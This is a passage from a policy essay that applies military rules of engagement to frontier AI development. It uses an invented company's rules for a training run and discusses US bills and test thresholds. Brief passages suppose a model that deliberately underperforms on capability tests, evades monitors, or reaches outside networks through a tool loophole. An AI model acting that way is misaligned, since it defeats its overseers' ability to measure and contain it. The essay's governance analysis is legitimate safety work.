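The most important difference between the proposals is what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. Under a licence, the company cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. Under an emergency power alone, the company may go ahead until the government has enough evidence to stop it. These are the restrictive and permissive defaults of military rules of engagement, applied to a whole industry.

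The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act may rarely apply. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This resembles the test for hostile intent, but a ship's captain can see an aircraft approaching, while the evidence about an AI model may stay unclear for a long time, as Karnofsky warned. An official limited to immediate dangers would have to let development continue in the meantime.

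The SAFE AI Act combines both approaches, but the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the standards would apply from about September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have few written rules about when to do so. Congress could reduce this problem by listing a few triggers in the law itself, such as a model entering an outside network without permission.

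#### Floors and ceilings

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Similarly, subordinate commanders can make a senior commander's rules stricter but not looser.

Congress was considering the opposite a few months earlier. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July and Trahan cosponsored, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

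Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a narrower bill in July to prevent AI from causing "catastrophic harm". It would require companies to have a kill switch and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order them to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee on energy and commerce, said in October that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The failure of OpenAI's switch in September is a good argument for requiring companies to test theirs, since an order to stop is of little use if the company cannot carry it out.

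In Britain, a House of Commons committee recommended a "power to stop" in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). Such committees can advise the government but cannot make law. Whoever drafts the power would still have to decide who may use it, on what evidence, and how a company could appeal.

### Lessons from weapons and nuclear plants

Even good tests leave some risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) borrows from weapons procurement and the classification of nuclear hazards, two fields where officials have made such decisions for decades. American practice in both fields shows what AI rules could take from them.

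The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, sorts each hazard in a new weapon by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. The combination determines who may accept the risk. Suppose a fault in a missile launcher could kill its crew. If the chance is "remote", the risk counts as serious, and an executive above the program manager must accept it. If the chance is "occasional", the risk is high, and the decision goes to the top acquisition official of the service. In both cases, a representative of the people who will use the weapon must formally agree first.

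This is close to a retained rule, and it means the person with a schedule to meet can't accept the largest risks. An AI version might let a research manager accept small risks and the chief executive accept moderate ones, while only a government could accept a risk of mass casualties. It would also relieve some of the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described.

The likelihood of harm from an AI model is hard to estimate. Engineers can test a launcher thousands of times, but nobody has a comparable record for a model helping to start a pandemic. By calling a risk improbable, a company could classify it at a lower level that its own executives are allowed to accept. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to check the estimate.

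The nuclear approach depends less on likelihood. The US Department of Energy ranks its more hazardous nuclear facilities in three categories, according to whether an accident could cause significant harm beyond the site, mainly on the site, or only close to the accident. Analysts choose the category largely from the type and quantity of radioactive material, without counting on safeguards that might fail. The operator then needs the department's approval of a written safety analysis.

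For AI, this would mean classifying a model by what it can do with its safeguards removed. That is sensible, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Regulators can weigh plutonium more reliably than they can measure a model's abilities, but it still makes sense for the regulator to establish how bad the worst case is before the company explains why it won't happen.

### Whether governments can do this well

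Governments may lack the expertise to write good rules for frontier AI. Trump shares this worry, and Kippen's complaint about lawyers who draft military rules partly supports it. But regulators can get help. The EU can appoint outside experts, two of the American bills rely on independent organisations, and Executive Order 14409 uses the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking. A lack of expertise is a stronger argument against writing detailed technical standards into a statute than against having a regulator that can update them.

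Companies also object to delay. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the original version of the order had a longer period of government access, which industry representatives argued would slow product releases. It would have, and slower releases can do harm, for instance by holding back a model that could help defenders fix security flaws. But Anthropic chose a six-week delay in November, so a 30-day review is not obviously too long. A fixed deadline for the regulator's decision would limit the harm, as long as missing it did not lead to automatic approval.

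The danger that industry will capture the regulator is harder to answer. Technology executives apparently helped to shrink the executive order before Trump signed it. In October Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to block the release of a dangerous model. Hashim favours strong regulation, but even readers who don't can see the problem with a company drafting the law that is supposed to bind it.

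Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied campaign groups asked for the reverse in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits. That would help, but a government can set weak standards too. Capture would be harder if states could keep stricter laws and outside evaluators could publish their disagreements, because a company would then have to influence more than one office. Military commanders help draft the rules that bind them, so the aim cannot be to exclude AI companies altogether. The companies should be able to comment on a rule but not have the final say.

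A national regulator could stop every developer in its own country at once, which would remove much of the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to give up its commitment to pause. Competition from abroad would remain, because the regulator could not stop foreign developers. A pause of a few months would matter little if the nearest foreign developer were far behind, but if it were close, it might take the lead.

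An outside authority could adopt a clause about careless rivals, as some company frameworks do, and would be better placed to apply it. A government's intelligence agencies can look for evidence about other developers' secret work, and the government doesn't lose sales if it concludes that everyone should wait.

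## An example set of development rules in the military format, and where the model does not fit

A board or regulator writing rules of engagement for AI development could start with a single training run. The annex below is the author's own example, for an invented company called Harrow. It follows the Sanremo format, with numbered rules, filled-in blanks and retained rules.

> **Rules for Run 7**
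>
> The Safety Committee, made up of Harrow's independent directors, issues these rules. Harrow's managers cannot change them.
>
> **Purpose.** These rules are meant to prevent the model from acting outside Harrow's control or helping anyone cause mass harm. Staff may cite this purpose to stop work, but not to continue work that a rule forbids.
>
> **Silence.** Routine engineering needs no permission. Anything that gives the model new access to the outside world, or involves a dangerous ability that no rule mentions, needs the Safety Committee's approval.
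>
> **Expiry.** These rules expire on 1 September 2027. The run stops then unless the Safety Committee has renewed them.
>
> **10 B (Training).** At each checkpoint, the team tests the model on 150 network-attack tasks. Training may continue if the whole 95% range for the score is below 50%. Otherwise the team pauses the run. The team may repeat the test once, on new tasks, and must then combine the results. Only the Safety Committee may approve training above this limit.
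>
> **20 B (Access).** The model may use only tools on the approved list, inside a sealed network with no internet access. The Head of Safety may add a tool for up to 14 days. Only the Safety Committee may approve internet access.
>
> **30 B (Internal use).** Staff outside the training and testing teams may use the model only after the Head of Safety has approved a review of its behaviour.
>
> **40 B (Release).** Harrow may release the model only after an outside auditor has reported on its safeguards and the Safety Committee has approved the release. Until then, only Harrow and the auditor have access.
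>
> **50 B (Halt).** Any employee, and any AI system that monitors the run, may halt it at any time. The duty officer must halt it within 10 minutes of an alert that the model has reached an outside network. The run stays halted until the Head of Safety approves a restart.

The card for engineers has five lines:

> 1. If the test range reaches 50%, pause the run.
> 2. Keep the model off the internet.
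> 3. Do not widen staff use of the model until the Head of Safety signs.
> 4. Do not release the model until the Safety Committee signs.
> 5. Anyone can halt the run. If in doubt, halt it and call the duty officer.

Some of these rules are close to existing practice. Rule 20 B resembles OpenAI's ban on internet access during training, which Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal oversight, the timing of tests and conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. The annex adds a default to every rule, so that a missing decision never counts as approval.

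### A score of 49%

At the fourth checkpoint, the model completes 74 of the 150 tasks, or 49%. The threshold is 50%, so a manager in a hurry would call this a pass. But 150 tasks is a small sample, and the model might have done better or worse on a different 150. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points

The range therefore runs from 41% to 57%. If Harrow repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate. Rule 10 B requires the whole range to be below 50%, so the team pauses the run without having to debate whether 49% is low enough.

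If the rule had depended only on the score, training would have continued. But based on this test alone, the chance that the model's true success rate is above the threshold is a little over 40%.

Under the stricter rule, some models that are safe by Harrow's own standard will have to wait for the Safety Committee. With 150 tasks, a model passes only if it completes 63 or fewer, so the effective threshold is 42%. Harrow could narrow the range by setting more tasks, but it would need about 9,600 to show that a score of 49% was really below 50%.

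The limit on repeating the test also matters, because a model with a true success rate of 49% would still complete 63 tasks or fewer about 5% of the time by luck. A team that could test it 14 times and report only the lowest score would probably pass.

People still have to make the harder decisions. The Safety Committee has to decide whether training can safely continue, perhaps with stronger barriers around the model. Someone also had to choose the 50% figure, and has to judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks. The range covers only chance variation in the sample, so if the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions, its real ability could be well above 57%.

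### A rival releases first

Suppose the Safety Committee lets the run finish after Harrow strengthens its security. The model is ready for release except for the auditor's report, which is due in three weeks. A rival then releases a comparable model without safeguards, and Harrow's chief executive asks for an exception:

> **Request 1, from the chief executive to the Safety Committee**
>
> 1. Reason: a rival has released a comparable model without safeguards. If the Safety Committee refuses, Harrow expects to lose $30 million in sales before the auditor reports.
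> 2. New rule requested: 40 C. Harrow may release the model to the public immediately.
> 3. Rule cancelled: 40 B.
> 4. Rules still in force: 10 B, 20 B, 30 B and 50 B.
> 5. Remarks: Harrow will keep its own safeguards on.

Under the annex, the model stays inside Harrow while the Safety Committee considers the request, because a rival's release doesn't count as permission under the rules. The chief executive can't approve his own request. The auditor can later read the request and the answer.

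Whether to grant the exception is a matter of judgement. The chief executive could argue that attackers already have the rival's model, so Harrow's would add little risk. That might be true, especially if Harrow's safeguards work, but the auditor has not yet confirmed that they do. The rival might also fix or withdraw its model, and Harrow could not easily undo the damage if Harrow's model proved more useful to attackers. If every company accepted this argument, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

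The Safety Committee should probably refuse 40 C and offer something narrower, much as the commander in the Sanremo example got one of the two rules he asked for. It could let 20 named security teams use the model for 30 days to find and fix flaws that the rival's customers might exploit. Harrow would still lose most of the $30 million. If the auditor needed a year instead of three weeks, the decision would be much harder, and Karnofsky's argument that a company achieves little by waiting alone would be stronger.

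### A company has no superior command

The Safety Committee is separate from Harrow's managers, but it is still part of the company. Shareholders could replace the independent directors, and the new directors could rewrite the annex. An army unit has no such power over the headquarters that issues its rules.

OpenAI tries to deal with this through vetoes in its September guidelines for training. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the reviewers of a run's safety documentation include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can block the run. Before the review, another member of the team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Auditors must also have enough access to check the argument. The vetoes are a useful protection against haste, but the reviewers who hold them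 all work for OpenAI.

A law could supply a real superior, as the bills in Congress would. The annex would need little rewriting, because a regulator could take the place of the Safety Committee. Many of the people who would work under such rules want governments involved. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in the summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

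OpenAI has also called for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its proposal, under which every developer would have to show at each of a series of thresholds that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal does not specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass. A forum discussion, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, quotes an earlier statement, from August, in which OpenAI's leaders promised to "act unilaterally in the meantime".

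So the objection is correct about any rules a company can issue today, including Harrow's, but it concerns who signs the annex rather than the format.

### There is no agreed law beneath the rules

The law of armed conflict forbids an attack that would cause excessive harm to civilians, even if a general issues a rule that permits the attack and doesn't mention them. Few of the laws that would apply if Harrow's Safety Committee approved a reckless release are as specific about how much risk is too much.

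The law of war is also less settled than this comparison suggests. Cole and colleagues note that countries have signed different treaties and sometimes interpret the same treaty differently. Their menu therefore offers several, often inconsistent, options for the same activity. They consider it more important for partners to tell the force commander their rules than to agree on every rule. Developers could similarly tell a common regulator what each of them permits.

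Existing law also binds AI companies. It forbids Harrow from deliberately breaking into other people's computers, and anyone its model harms may be able to sue for negligence. OpenAI already separates its legal duties from its stricter internal practices, much as armies add policy limits to legal ones.

Still, much of the law that applies to developers either requires documents or takes effect only after somebody has been hurt. Rules for a developer therefore have to contain some of the absolute limits that soldiers get from the law. Harrow's annex has none, since the Safety Committee can approve anything. A better version would include at least one prohibition to which nobody can approve exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the weights of any model that can create a biological weapon without human help. Only a legislature could ensure that the company didn't delete the ban.

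### The tests are uncertain, and stopping at a threshold may be too late

The 49% case shows how to deal with a small sample. The problem is more serious if nobody knows how to prove that a capable model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans under which a company must halt if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake earlier, in case the brakes are weaker than he thinks.

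Westover also expects the safety cases to be poor. Since there is no mature science of assessing these risks, auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies could do the same dangerous things with the auditors' approval, and auditors might treat some companies more leniently than others.

As a stopgap, he would prefer cruder limits that don't depend on assessing each model. For example, a law could ban using any model less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power that companies use for that research. An inspector can check the age of a model much more easily than the quality of an argument about it. But a crude limit also stops harmless and useful work, and keeps doing so even if the evidence becomes reassuring.

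Both kinds of limit would fit in the annex. Harrow could add a rule 60 A: "No model may do AI research until six months after its training ends." So Westover's argument is a reason to choose different triggers, or add a crude limit as a backstop, rather than give up on rules fixed in advance.

He does identify a real gap in the five rules. They govern what Harrow does with its model, but none of them would bind a thief who copied the weights. The methods for making the model are also worth stealing, even if Harrow never releases anything. The annex would need another rule requiring Harrow to stop training whenever its security fell below the level an outside tester had approved for a model of that ability.

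### The test may stop tracking the danger

Harrow uses the number of network-attack tasks its model can complete as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the danger it wants to prevent. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when its proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule may be overinclusive, covering harmless conduct, or underinclusive, missing harmful conduct.

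Some gap between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. The article borrows the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The gap becomes a problem when it is large or when someone learns to exploit it.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing one orbit. Since an object was not "in orbit" until it had gone round once, the missiles did not violate the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording in 1979.

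Rule 20 B has a similar loophole. It bans internet access, but an approved tool might pass the model's questions to a chatbot run by another company. The model would then be in contact with the outside world without internet access in the usual sense.

Technical progress can make a proxy useless even if nobody tries to evade it. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to raise the limit repeatedly, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then people could also link many unrestricted machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, which made the limit nearly pointless, but the government kept using the same measure until 2006.

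Laws that identify dangerous AI models by the computing power used in training have the same problem. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually misses a growing number of dangerous models. Computing also gets cheaper, so the threshold catches more models that are no longer unusual.

Tests of ability are also weak because the model can change its behaviour in response to them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test and adapt to it without anyone telling it to. Run 7 could in principle pass rule 10 B by doing badly on purpose.

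The Institute for Law & AI recommends that rules state their purpose, and that regulators review them often and update them quickly. Issues in Science and Technology suggests several measures instead of a single score, and an expiry date for each major testing scheme. The annex has a purpose and an expiry date, but only one test. More tests would be harder to fool but would also cause more false alarms. If a harmless model had a 10% chance of failing each of five unrelated tests, it would fail at least one about 41% of the time.

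A statement of purpose can also be abused. A manager could argue that Run 7 is obviously safe, so continuing it would serve the purpose even though rule 10 B requires a pause. The annex therefore lets staff use the purpose only to stop work. An engineer who noticed the chatbot loophole could halt the run without waiting for the Safety Committee to rewrite 20 B.

### AI agents do much of the work

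Rules of engagement are written for people who can understand an order and answer for disobeying it. Software agents, which can't be tried and punished as soldiers can, increasingly do the work of AI development. OpenAI wrote in August that it expected models "to soon drive most security work", including defending against other models. Its monitoring already uses automated investigators to examine what a model in training has done.

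Copying the annex into the agents' instructions would help only if the agents followed it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) separates the problem of specifying how AI systems should act from the technical problem of making them comply. Rules of engagement specify how soldiers should act. To make soldiers comply, armies rely on training and punishment, and neither works on an AI agent as it does on a soldier.

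Harrow could instead make a person responsible for each group of agents, as a commander answers for the guns under his command. If an agent gave Run 7 an unapproved tool, the engineer who had started the agent would have to explain it. That is fair only if the engineer could realistically have prevented it. Where the agents act too quickly for anyone to supervise, Harrow would have to enforce the rule with physical or software barriers that stop an agent from connecting the tool.

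The defaults become more important as well. A duty officer can't read the logs of thousands of agents, and may be asleep. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's training guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Rule 50 B would be better with the same provision. It already lets a monitoring system halt the run but not restart it, because restarting by mistake could be dangerous, while a mistaken halt wastes some computing time.

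This reply holds only if people still understand what the agents are doing. If AI systems designed the next model, wrote its tests and monitored its training, the Head of Safety would be signing reviews she could not check. Harrow's rules could slow the work until people caught up, but only if its leaders accepted the delay.

### Published rules may reveal secrets

Almost all the reviewers of the Sanremo handbook thought that real rules of engagement had to be secret, according to Cole and colleagues. An enemy who knows exactly when soldiers may fire can stay just short of that point. A developer has some of the same worries. Publishing how its monitors work could help attackers, or a model in training, avoid them, and publishing the test questions could spoil the test. According to Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard tests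 had accidentally got into the model's training data.

But most of Harrow's annex, such as the rules that training pauses at 50% and that the Safety Committee approves releases, would be of very little use to an attacker. Harrow could publish the rules, the thresholds and the results, and share the 150 tasks and the details of its monitoring only with the auditor and the regulator. A rival might learn roughly how capable the next model was, which would hurt Harrow commercially but hardly endanger the public.

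Navies already divide information this way. The Sanremo handbook includes model announcements that a force can use to tell other ships which area to avoid and which radio channel to use, and to warn them that it may fire on a vessel that enters without permission. The captain's full orders stay secret, but people who could get hurt know enough to keep clear.
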